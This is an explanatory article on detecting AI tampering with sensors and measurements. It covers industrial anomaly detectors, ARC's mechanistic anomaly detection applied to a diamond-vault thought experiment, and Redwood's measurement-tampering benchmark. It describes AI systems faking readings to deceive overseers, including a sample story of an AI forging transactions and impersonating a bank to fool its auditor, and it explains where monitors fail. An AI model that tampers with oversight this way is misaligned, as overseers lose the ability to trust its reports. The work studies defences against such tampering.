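Few plants have an exact matrix H. Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, describe the common substitute, a model trained on normal operation to predict the next readings. It raises an alarm if the real readings differ too much from its prediction. This is the residual test with a learned model in place of known equations.

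Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to represent attacks. One alteration replayed an earlier stretch of readings, and another changed related readings together so that the physical relations between them still held. Blakely limited false alarms to 0.1% of normal data, which at one check per second would still be about 86 false alarms a day.

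In the simulation, classical statistical methods detected six of the seven kinds of disturbance at a rate of 1.00, while neural networks detected two kinds at a rate of 0.89 or more. These rates are for disturbances that were often far from normal operation but too small to set off a simple limit alarm. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked higher in the simulation still tended to rank higher on the real data. A simulation can therefore help an overseer choose a detector, but it is a poor guide to how much tampering the detector will catch. Blakely's attacker was also fairly weak, since it did not adapt its disturbances to the detectors.

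Results on older benchmarks are also mixed. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports its detector's F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored 0.832 on SWaT, a dataset from a water treatment testbed, and 0.615 on WADI, a dataset from a water distribution testbed. Even on SWaT, it caught only about 77% of what it should have flagged.

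All these detectors depend on clean examples of normal operation, much as Redwood's approach depends on its trusted set. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the training data of 11 detectors on SWaT, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. Mixing in attack data did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a reading by its distance from similar past readings. Some other methods remained fairly stable, but a detector's score with clean training data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination. If an overseer wrongly trusts a few tampered examples, detection may therefore suffer more than the clean results suggest.

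### Making tampering harder than the task

An overseer can also try to harden the sensors until tampering takes more effort than doing the job. ARC's post discusses this as a fallback in case no method can distinguish tampering from success inside the predictor. Developers would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and pay people to attack them.

ARC sees several reasons for hope. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding in the modern world without leaving a trace. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for their weaknesses, so people would not face a capable AI unaided. The sensors would only need to provide enough evidence to settle a debate about whether tampering could explain a particular record of actions and observations; they would not need to recognise every rebellion automatically. The judges could also reject anything needlessly strange.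 Many of the frightening plans require the AI to build or recruit other agents to do the tampering, which overseers can watch for.

ARC gives two reasons for fear. The first concerns the dataset in the data centre. The outcome depends on what the predictor takes a "sensor reading" to be, and ARC expects even deeper ambiguities in practice. The second is that the most capable AI systems would in a strong sense "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. ARC considers this situation highly unstable, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock could tip the balance.

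Whether tampering is harder than the task also depends on the task. Hardened sensors may be enough when the task is to guard a diamond against an ordinary thief. But if the owner sets a target that no honest plan can reach, any possible tampering is easier than reaching it honestly.

An overseer could also hide some of the sensors to keep them out of the AI's reach. The Alignment Research Center considered this in its post on counterexamples and was not convinced that the sensors would stay hidden. An AI might notice them, or infer their likely positions from the overseer's past behaviour, and then tamper with any it found.

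Checking the room afterwards has a similar weakness, because the AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the result. The overseer could ask another AI to propose a revealing experiment, but that experiment could itself involve tampering, which would then look like proof that something was wrong. The overseer might respond by trusting only short experiments, on the theory that exposing an existing fake takes fewer steps than staging one. The Alignment Research Center imagines tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. Exposing a 200-step fake would then take 10 steps, but exposing a 3,100-step fake would take 300. If false evidence can be staged from scratch in 200 steps, an overseer who trusts only experiments shorter than that would miss the 3,100-step fake.

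### What does not carry over from plants?

The detection theorem needs a known relation between states and readings, but the relation does not have to be linear. Mishra and colleagues extend their argument to noiseless nonlinear systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same 2s condition for one class of them. Fung and colleagues write that detectors based on physical equations suit systems that closely follow the laws of physics, such as robots and power grids. No comparable equations connect the state of a company with what its auditor will find.

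Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same during the observation, which they consider realistic if seizing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But an AI system that runs for months may have time to seize one sensor after another. An overseer also has to assume a value of s, which can't be derived from the mathematics. If more than s sensors are corrupted, the guarantee no longer applies.

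More fundamentally, the overseer needs a complete list of possible states. When the robot in the toy vault fakes the diamond with rocks, the cameras correctly report the colour in front of them, and the plate correctly reports the weight on it. If the overseer's model of the vault contains only "diamond present" and "diamond gone", these readings count as corrupted. If it also contains states with well-placed rocks, the corruption a is zero, because two different states produce identical readings while every sensor works. The overseer could add a hardness test to tell diamonds from rocks, but would then have to know that no other object in the vault could pass it.

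## How can a consistent fake still have a different cause?

The robot's rocks produce the same readings as the diamond, but the readings agree for a different reason. When the diamond is in place, the cameras and the plate agree because they all respond to one object. The rocks make them agree because the robot picked two of the right colour and a third of the right weight, and pushed each to the right spot.

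A perfect fake preserves every correlation an overseer could check, whether between two cameras, between a camera and the plate, or between consecutive frames. It changes only the reason for these correlations, so a detector would have to look at that reason.

### Three thefts that leave the footage unchanged

The Alignment Research Center starts from an explanation of ordinary footage. A camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms. The arrangement hardly changes from one frame to the next, so the picture hardly changes either. Three thefts leave the picture just as steady:

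- **A swapped diamond.** Between two frames, a robber takes the diamond and puts down a fake that reflects light in the same way. The arrangement of atoms did change. The picture stayed the same because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built something to match it.
- **A tampered camera.** The robber feeds false footage into the camera's cable. The picture no longer comes from light reflected off the pedestal, so nothing about the atoms there can explain it.
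- **An exact replica.** The robber puts down a copy with every atom in the right position. The camera works, and the arrangement is the same before and after. But atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them. Here there was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because someone planned it that way.

ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear for the normal reason. If some action did leave the normal reason intact, ARC would be willing to define that action as "not stealing the diamond". The claim is therefore partly a matter of definition, and its usefulness in practice depends on whether the definition matches what the owner wants.

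The replica is a awkward case because an owner who only wants to sell the diamond has arguably lost nothing. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers an atomic replica of a strawberry, which ARC's test would also reject. The post's author at first thought this was a bug but later came to think it was exactly right. Someone who asks an AI to move them across town does not want it to kill them and produce a perfect copy at the destination. The strict standard is clearly safer for people, though it gives diamond owners an occasional false alarm.

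### Why look inside a predictor?

The predictor that forecasts the readings is a computation, so the overseer can record every number in it and run it again with changes. If the forecast shows a diamond, the overseer can look for the part of the computation that caused this. The overseer cannot similarly trace the light in the vault back to the atoms that reflected it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) distinguishes two answers to why a predictor forecasts a steady picture. One is that its developers trained it to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. This is true but unhelpful, because the same training also produced the forecasts of fakes. The other answer leaves out the training and explains how the predictor's particular weights (the numbers that training adjusts) turn these inputs into that forecast. ARC calls this the mechanistic explanation, and it will differ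 from one predictor to another. A simple predictor might keep a list of objects whose properties it treats as stable, including the diamond, while a more complex one might simulate atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence follows from the physics.

All this assumes that the predictor first computes, in some form, what happens to the diamond and then derives the readings from that. A predictor that only repeats the last frame would be right both when the vault is quiet and when a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames. It would use the same computation in both cases, so a detector would find no difference. Such a crude predictor would fail as soon as anything moved, so varied training footage should favour predictors that track objects. But accurate forecasts alone do not prove that a predictor does so.

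In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC said the test should cover the AI's forecast and its judgment of whether the forecast shows a diamond, but not its choice of actions. Suppose the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. The AI has never had to think about chess before, so its planning would look abnormal even if the plan was honest. The overseer only needs to know whether the action leads to a diamond appearing on camera in the usual way. Xu's simplest version also assumes that the predictor is not trying to fool anyone, an assumption Xu considers unrealistic in a variety of cases.

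ARC calls this approach *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs, such as a factory part that is too heavy. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the inputs and outputs look normal. Unusual inputs can also be processed in the usual way. A model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than it has ever seen and still add them by the same method, which should not raise an alarm. ARC also describes a program that draws random shapes and a detector that fires when there is a square in the middle of the image. The detector usually fires because the program drew a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The image then looks ordinary, even though the detector fired for a different reason.

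### Finding a glider

ARC works through the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, fixed rules determine which cells live, based on how many of their neighbours are alive. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps if nothing gets in its way.

Some scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive. The scientists do not know the rules and have never seen a glider. They only notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A.

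Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, the paired firing would occur on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% × 0.1%). It occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model to reproduce the readings. They don't know that the model works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps.

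An explanation, in ARC's sense, starts by treating everything in the computation as independent and then adds the connections that matter. The crudest version tracks only the probability that a cell is alive, which is 10% at the start, 5% after one step, and so on. It treats A and B as unrelated, so it predicts 0.0001% and leaves the excess unexplained.

A better explanation follows one chain of events. The random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider in the right place. If it does, the cells ahead of the glider are probably empty, and the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This predicts paired firings on about 0.004% of steps, 40 times the independent rate but less than half of what the scientists observe. ARC admits that the estimate is "not very good" and attributes part of the shortfall to gliders that form after the start. The explanation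 still identifies the right kind of cause.

The explanation relies on two events happening together, which are that the five cells of a glider appear and that nothing blocks their path. To test a new paired firing, the scientists check in the model's computation whether both events happened. If one glider passed through A and a different one through B, the sensors show the usual pattern, but no single glider travelled from A to B. The same is true if a glider crashes on the way and a new one forms nearby and continues towards B.

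A person could read an explanation this short and see what a glider is. ARC does not expect that to work for a model with trillions of parameters, so it wants a test that a computer can run without anyone understanding the explanation.

### The detection procedure

A realistic explanation contains several causes. ARC imagines one in which gliders produce paired firings on 0.004% of steps, coincidences on 0.0001%, and a spreading pattern called an acorn on 0.000001%. A new case caused by an acorn would count as explained, because the explanation includes acorns. The same would happen in the vault if the trusted set contained a little unnoticed tampering, or if the predictor merely assigned some probability to tampering in that set.

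The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a stricter test:

1. Find an explanation of the regularity on the trusted set, for example of the fact that the diamond often appears safe.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this regularity that tampering could account for in the trusted set.
3. Consider every *sub-explanation*, a version that keeps some of the causes and drops others, as long as it still covers at least 1 − ε of the regularity.
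4. When the predictor forecasts good readings in a new case, check whether all of these sub-explanations cover it. If any of them fails to, flag the case.

The overseer doesn't need to know which causes are bad. If all the tampering in the trusted set accounts for less than ε, the explanation with only the honest causes covers more than 1 − ε. That explanation is one of the sub-explanations in the third step, and it will not cover any new case of tampering.

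The choice of ε matters. For example, suppose good readings in the trusted set have four separate causes. A sub-explanation can leave out a cause if the remaining causes still cover enough of the set, and the procedure then flags new cases that depend on the omitted cause.

| Cause of the good readings | Share | Covered without it | ε = 0.001% | ε = 0.02% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 95% | 5% | pass | pass | pass |
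| A thief gives up at the locked door | 4.94% | 95.06% | pass | pass | pass |
| A thief drops the diamond and it lands back on the plate | 0.05% | 99.95% | pass | pass | flag |
| Someone fakes the readings | 0.01% | 99.99% | pass | flag | flag |

With ε at 0.001%, a sub-explanation must cover 99.999% of the regularity. No sub-explanation can cover that much without the faked readings, so the procedure doesn't flag new fakes. At 0.02%, the overseer can drop the fakes but not the lucky landing, so the procedure flags only the fakes, which is the ideal result. At 0.1%, it flags the lucky landing too.

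There may be no ideal value of ε. ARC imagines a billion equally important ways for objects to stay in place and sets ε to one in a billion. Each way is then as easy to drop as tampering, and the procedure could flag an ordinary night. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable. The overseer could clean the trusted set further and lower ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans that rely on the different causes about as often as the trusted examples do.

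The procedure would fail if sub-explanations could be arbitrary. Suppose someone split the glider explanation in two, with one half for grids where cell 33,004 starts alive and the other for all other grids. With enough such conditions, they could flag any new case by finding a detail that is true of it but rare in the trusted set, then dropping the half that applies to that detail. ARC hopes to rule this out by allowing only parts of one fixed explanation. An explanation of gliders with no condition about cell 33,004 would have no such half to drop.

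The overseer's choice of which regularity to explain also matters. In ARC's example with gliders, coincidences and acorns, the correlation between the sensors picks out the glider better than the firings themselves do. Coincidences make up about 2.4% of the paired firings, so a sub-explanation that has to cover 99.9% of the firings must include them, and a coincidence would then pass as a glider. But coincidences contribute nothing to the excess of paired firings over what we would expect if the sensors fired independently. Gliders account for about 99.975% of that excess and acorns for the rest, so the scientists can drop both coincidences and acorns.

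### A new defence also looks abnormal

Suppose a thief tries to steal the diamond, which never happened in any trusted example. The AI could stop the thief with a defence it has never used before, or let the diamond go and fake the readings. Neither plan was part of the explanation for the trusted set, so the procedure as described flags both. The Alignment Research Center remarks that the method may then "work too well", since it flags creative solutions as well as tampering.

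Such a detector could still be useful if people had time to inspect every alarm. Xu described this arrangement to Filan: people examine each unfamiliar mechanism and add it to an approved list if it is harmless. But an AI that has to respond to new threats needs more freedom. In Xu's words, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason".

ARC sees no way to achieve this with a single sensor, because the explanation of one good reading runs all the way back through whatever kept the diamond safe. Two sensors make it possible to triangulate. The causes of both readings form two chains, and the overseer can look for the latest point that the chains share:

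| What happens | How the readings come about | Latest common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | no theft → diamond safe → camera and plate look good | diamond safe |
| The AI stops a thief | new defence → diamond safe → camera and plate look good | diamond safe |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes both sensors | tampering with camera → camera looks good; tampering with plate → plate looks good | the decision to tamper |

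Whether no one attempted a theft or the AI prevented one, the diamond is safe, and its safety causes the sensor readings. Faked readings bypass that step. They may well share a cause, the thief's decision, but it is a different cause and occurs earlier in the chain of events.

### What the covariance adds

To find the meeting point automatically, ARC uses the *covariance* of the two sensors, which measures how much more often they agree than independence would predict. For sensors that give yes-or-no readings it is

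Cov(camera, plate) = P(both good) − P(camera good) × P(plate good).

Xu gave an example in which the diamond is in the vault half the time, so each sensor looks good in 50% of cases. Independent sensors would both look good in 25% of cases, but these do so in 50%, because both depend on the same diamond. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This equals the *variance* of "diamond safe", which measures how much the outcome varies from case to case. For a yes-or-no outcome with even chances, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5. All of the covariance therefore comes from the diamond being there in some cases and not in others. If the diamond had never been missing in the trusted set, the covariance would be 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. So the trusted set needs some cases in which the diamond is gone and nobody hides its absence, such as when the owner has taken it out for cleaning.

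The revised procedure considers only sub-explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the covariance on the trusted set and separately explain why the camera looks good in the new case and why the plate looks good there. It flags the case if any of these sub-explanations doesn't explain the *agreement* between camera and plate.

When the AI uses a new defence, a sub-explanation of the camera's reading has to include the step from "the AI stops the thief" to "the diamond is safe", and the plate's reading requires the same step. To explain the covariance on the trusted set, the sub-explanation must also include the link between "the diamond is safe" and the sensors' agreement. Together these steps also explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so the defence passes.

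For the fake, one sub-explanation includes "tampering makes the camera look good" and "tampering makes the plate look good", but leaves out the step where tampering makes the two agree. Leaving out that step barely weakens the explanation on the trusted set, so the sub-explanation still qualifies. In the new case, it explains each reading but not why they agree, so the procedure flags the fake.

An explanation can cover why the camera looks good and why the plate looks good without covering why both do, but only if an explanation is a list of particular deductions, so that one can be left out even when it would be obvious to a person. Xu conceded to Filan that this sounds absurd. Suppose that whenever the diamond is missing, each sensor has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of malfunctioning and showing a diamond. Both do so in one in a million of these cases. An explanation that assumes the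 sensors never malfunction together fails to account for about a millionth of the trusted cases with two good readings, but it completely fails to explain two good readings when someone has deliberately set off both faults. The procedure is designed to detect this difference.

Xu also described a vault with five levers. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the thief. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. Each lever costs $1 to pull, so an AI looking for the cheapest way to get two good readings will spend $2 on the sensors instead of $3 on the wall. An ordinary anomaly detector would reject both plans, because nobody had ever pulled any of the levers. The revised test is meant to accept the wall and reject the sensor plan, because the trusted set never required a connection between the fourth and fifth levers.

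Filan objected that both faked readings could have a single cause: the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond, and it is good at getting what it wants. If an explanation could stop there, a detector might accept this simple common cause if the AI had been aiming for good readings all along. Xu replied that wanting a result does not bring it about, so an explanation must trace how the particular action affects each sensor. Xu admitted that this area was confusing and thought it simpler to consider only predictors, not AI systems that choose actions. The reply depends on explanations having the right level of detail, which nobody has specified.

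Triangulation also ties the meaning of "diamond safe" to the sensors the overseer started with. If the owner adds a sixth camera to the original five, Xu expects the AI to ignore it by default when choosing actions. The overseer would need a new trusted set that includes the sixth camera, and could use the first five to check it. Replacing all the cameras at once would leave nothing to check the new ones against.

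### A former ARC researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised several objections to the plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In one example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary could class this case as normal and still exclude tampering. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in outlandish situations, while Matolcsi expected them whenever a thief brought a somewhat different drill. But Matolcsi was not sure that this disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

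Matolcsi describes ARC's answer to new defences in more physical terms than ARC's own post does. In this description, some actions are deleted from the AI's plan. If the plan was honest, the cameras will still agree with each other, even if they show an empty vault. If the plan involved tampering, the deletion may leave only one camera faked, so that the two contradict each other. A predictor that can forecast the results of such partial plans would reveal the contradiction without anyone carrying them out. This would combine the two differences between real and fake positives, because it uses the different cause of a perfect fake to produce the evidence that a failed fake would have left.

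Matolcsi calls this clever and thinks that experiments of this sort are promising, but raises four difficulties:

- It is unclear how ARC's explanations would help to carry out the deletions.
- Checking every subset of a plan takes far too long. A plan with only 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion subsets. Matolcsi is not very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably avoid checking them all.
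- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. Deleting half of its actions could then mean that nobody turns up, which leaves an honest picture of an empty vault. ARC's idea here is to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But the explanation of an honest plan also contains parts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi has no idea whether the forecast would stay coherent without them.
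- If a robber also tries to tamper and the AI defends every camera, deleting half of the defence leaves half of the cameras faked. The procedure would then flag an honest AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution to it.

### What is an explanation?

The procedure relies on a notion of "explanation" that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not fully defined in 2022 and still has not. ARC wants an argument that makes the result unsurprising but that further considerations could overturn. It doesn't require a proof, because nobody expects to prove that a large simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place. Its candidate approach is to presume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, as in the calculation for gliders. It also mentions causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as a possible alternative.

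A second gap is that correlation is a property of many cases, and it is unclear what it means for one new case to be correlated or for an explanation to "capture" the correlation in it. ARC believes it can make sense of this for *cumulant propagation*, a technique that carries averages, variances, covariances and their higher-order counterparts through a computation one layer at a time. It does not know whether the idea works more generally.

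In 2025 ARC turned to a narrower goal that it could test. One way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling in the same time. With time for n runs, sampling has an expected squared error of Var/n, where Var is the variance of the network's output, and the mechanistic estimate should match this. The estimate has to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

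ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" either, but an example illustrates it. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing found so far in the network's structure gives a reason to expect 1 on the untested inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can give 1 as its estimate. The same caution is useful against a system that behaves well whenever someone checks.

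By the end of 2025, ARC had a method that matched sampling at estimating how much of space lies on the chosen side of many random planes. It believed it had another for networks with random weights, supported by an experimental demonstration and a sketch of a proof. It reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an interim update from 2026, extends the methods to a wider family of random problems. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve its estimates for random networks. This work is still far from handling a fully trained predictor of camera footage, and it doesn't test whether explanations can be used to distinguish a real diamond from a fake.

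Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, has since answered part of an older objection in the comments on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". If an explanation can take these as given, it might also take "the model tells the truth" as given. In the vault, an explanation that took "the camera and the plate agree" as given would cover a fake just as well as the real thing. ARC used to think it would have to take some facts about the computation itself as given. Christiano writes that it now aims to explain everything inside the computation and take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so it would be a poor choice for a fact to leave unexplained. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the plan look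 much more ambitious, and ARC has not yet tested it on real data.

A 2026 overview of ARC's research, which gives one researcher's own view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. The researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

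In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano also justifies the order of work on the grounds that finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding it is much harder than producing the behaviour was. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete and, if the approach fails, sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

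## Have detectors built on these differences worked in experiments?

Such detectors have worked in some experiments and failed in others. In the benchmark Redwood published in 2023, Roger and colleagues tested several detectors on four datasets. The best one caught most of the fakes in the Python vault and was useful, though far from perfect, on stories about an AI with a profit target. On a third dataset it beat the simplest methods but fell well short of what was achievable, and on the fourth it did worse than those methods. EleutherAI, an AI research group, later tried to detect unusual processing inside language models. Detection was often perfect on arithmetic questions, but on other subjects it ranged from near perfect to no better than chance.

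Both groups report an *AUROC*. In Redwood's experiments, this is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a better score than a randomly chosen fake positive. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but not how many false alarms it would raise in use, because that depends on the threshold the overseer sets.

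### The four datasets

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label. Roger and colleagues withheld the true labels of the untrusted examples from the detectors and used those labels for scoring. They also used the labels to choose which methods to present in the main part of the paper, so those methods may look slightly better than they would on fresh data.

*Diamond in a vault* is the set of Python programs with a protector and a robber. In one of them, the vault's list of contents holds only a diamond until the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end. The robber removes the last item, which is now the glass, so the diamond stays and all three measurements come out good. If the protector had done nothing, the same robber would have taken the diamond.

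A generator assembles these programs from 105 handwritten templates for single actions. The trusted set uses only the 29 easy templates, in which no measurement ever looks good when the diamond is gone. The other 76 make tampering possible. For example, one template rewrites the hardness measurement so that it reports a diamond whenever the printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program with this step needs to fake only the printout to fool both measurements.

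The vault's training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, half of them with the diamond still in place, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 15% have mixed readings, and 35% have uniformly bad readings. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the hard templates.

GPT-4 wrote the *generated stories* about an AI with a profit target. Each story stops before the AI carries out its plan. GPT-4 then answered questions about what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be in the account. In one real positive, a computer plans to earn $1 billion in two years from patents. In one fake positive, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to convince its overseers that it has done so. It plans to copy the bank's website, email the auditor to say that the bank's address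 has changed, forge transactions, and create a synthetic voice for every invented customer.

A detector can't succeed on this dataset just by looking for mentions of crime, because in many untrusted stories the AI makes real money by methods that sound like tampering, such as hacking or identity theft. The trusted stories are also much plainer, because the researchers always told GPT-4 to write them in very simple English.

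Roger and colleagues call their third dataset, *text properties*, "very artificial and convoluted". Each example is a passage of text with a list of conditional editing instructions, such as "if the text has technical content, add ranting". If the last condition holds, the editor must add expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The three measurements check whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference, and the outcome is whether the last condition held. Other instructions can make each measurement positive even when the last condition doesn't hold, for example by adding happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a mention of an action film.

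In *function correctness*, the dataset of programs and their tests, the researchers built the trusted set from functions of four lines or fewer, leaving out incorrect ones that passed at least one test. The predictor sees the tests along with the program, which makes it easier to predict which incorrect programs will pass. The researchers admit that giving it the tests is very unrealistic.

| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
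|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | diamond is in the vault | AI makes its target profit | last condition holds | program is correct |
| Measurements | shine, hardness, printed contents | website, phone call, transactions | emotions, predictions, film reference | usually 5 to 10 tests |
| Training examples | 25,000 | 3,825 | 5,313 | 113,560 |
| Trusted share | 20% | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| Fake positive share | 8% | 13% | 2% | 4.5% |

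The shares in the table refer to all training examples, trusted and untrusted. In the text dataset, 2% is only about a hundred fakes.

### From a predictor to a detector

The method that uses mixed readings, which Roger and colleagues call *probing for evidence of tampering*, has four steps:

1. Train a language model on all the examples to forecast each measurement and also whether all of them will look good. This is the predictor.
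2. Freeze the predictor and record its internal state at the point where it makes the overall forecast.
3. Label every trusted example "no tampering" and every untrusted example with mixed readings "tampering". Leave out all other untrusted examples.
4. Train a linear probe, a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, to separate the two groups. Then apply it to untrusted cases in which every reading is good.

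In the vault, the probe trains on 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 mixed ones. None of them involve complete tampering, so the probe can succeed only if the predictor represents complete tampering much as it represents partial tampering.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* tries to use the fact that a consistent fake has a different cause from genuine good readings. Suppose the predictor separately computes whether the diamond is present and which measurements the protector has faked, and combines the two to make its forecasts. In the trusted set, all the readings look good only when the diamond is present. Complete fakes in the untrusted set train the predictor to expect that tampering can have the same result. Exclusion fine-tuning therefore leaves untrusted examples with uniformly good readings out of the training for the overall forecast, but still uses them to train the forecasts of single measurements.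 If this works as intended, the overall forecast comes to depend on whether the diamond is present and not on signs of tampering, so a fake gets a low score.

Two other methods use the predictor without relying on disagreement between measurements. The *dirtiness probe* learns to separate trusted from untrusted examples among those with good readings. All positives in the untrusted set are unfamiliar, but the fake ones may be more so. *Probing after concept erasure* first removes from the predictor's internal state the direction that best distinguishes "all readings good" from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the remaining information concerns the outcome itself.

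The researchers compared these methods with two simple baselines. One trains a language model on only the trusted set, which might teach it to recognise the outcome. The other uses the probability the predictor assigns to all readings being good, which might be lower when the readings are faked. For an upper bound, they trained a probe on the true labels, which a real overseer would not have.

### How well did they do on the vault?

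On one version of the vault, the probe trained on mixed readings reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the methods came to the ceiling. In their results section, they write that four methods beat the simple baselines but none comes close to the ceiling. In their summary of the datasets, they write that the four methods "come close to matching" it, and in the discussion they say some methods almost match it on both the vault and the stories. Their detailed results for the stories contradict the discussion, since they report a large gap there. On the vault, detectors trained without any labelled fakes clearly did much better than the baselines, though the best one still ranked about 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

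An overseer also has to choose a threshold without knowing the true labels. The researchers did this by fitting two bell curves to the scores of all cases with good readings and treating the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to miss 5% of fakes and missed 3.8% with the mixed-readings probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. They warn that this may be harder in practice, because different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of scores.

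As a rough calculation, if real and fake positives had bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about 33% of the real positives. At an AUROC of 0.99, it would flag about 5%. On the vault's untrusted training data, the 0.93 detector would remove 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes and about 2,600 of the 8,000 real positives. The share of fakes among the good-looking programs would fall from 20% to under 2%.

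That may be enough for filtering training data, where an overseer can tolerate losing some good examples. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious cases would keep a system from learning to tamper. The detector would be a poor safeguard where missing a single fake could be catastrophic.

Several checks concern whether the detectors had learned something general:

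- They did about as well on programs that used action templates absent from the training data. A detector could therefore help with some kinds of tampering it has never met, at least if they resemble the known ones as closely as these templates resemble each other.
- When the proportion of fakes in the training data changed, the mixed-readings probe and the dirtiness probe stayed accurate. Probing after concept erasure beat them when fakes were common relative to real positives. An overseer wouldn't know the proportion in advance, so the researchers suggest combining methods.
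- Replacing Python keywords and common words with random letters barely affected the forecasts or the detectors. The predictor had previously trained on a large amount of code, but evidently made little use of what it had learned about Python syntax.

The result of the last check is slightly worrying. The researchers take it as a hint that their models mostly pick up patterns in the data that have little to do with knowledge of Python. They note that a method may work on these generated programs by using patterns quite unlike those in realistic data.

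### Results on the other three datasets

On the stories, a probe trained with true labels was almost perfect, so the predictor's internal state contained the answer. The mixed-readings probe recovered it better than any other method but was still far from perfect. The dirtiness probe and probing after concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5 because they had learned a rule that worked on trusted stories but systematically ranked fakes above real positives in untrusted ones.

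Roger and colleagues also made an easier version, without outside hackers and with few honest plans that sound like tampering. The mixed-readings probe and the dirtiness probe solved it completely, as far as the researchers could measure. Both also worked reasonably well when not all the trusted stories were in simple English.

As described earlier, the probe failed on a version in which each story states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Part of the problem seems to be that the probe was built on a model trained to predict the measurements. When the researchers instead trained a whole model from scratch to recognise evidence of tampering, some variants reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. They suggest that learning to predict the measurements first trains the model to attend to what the auditor will find, and the probe then detects this information instead of the tampering.

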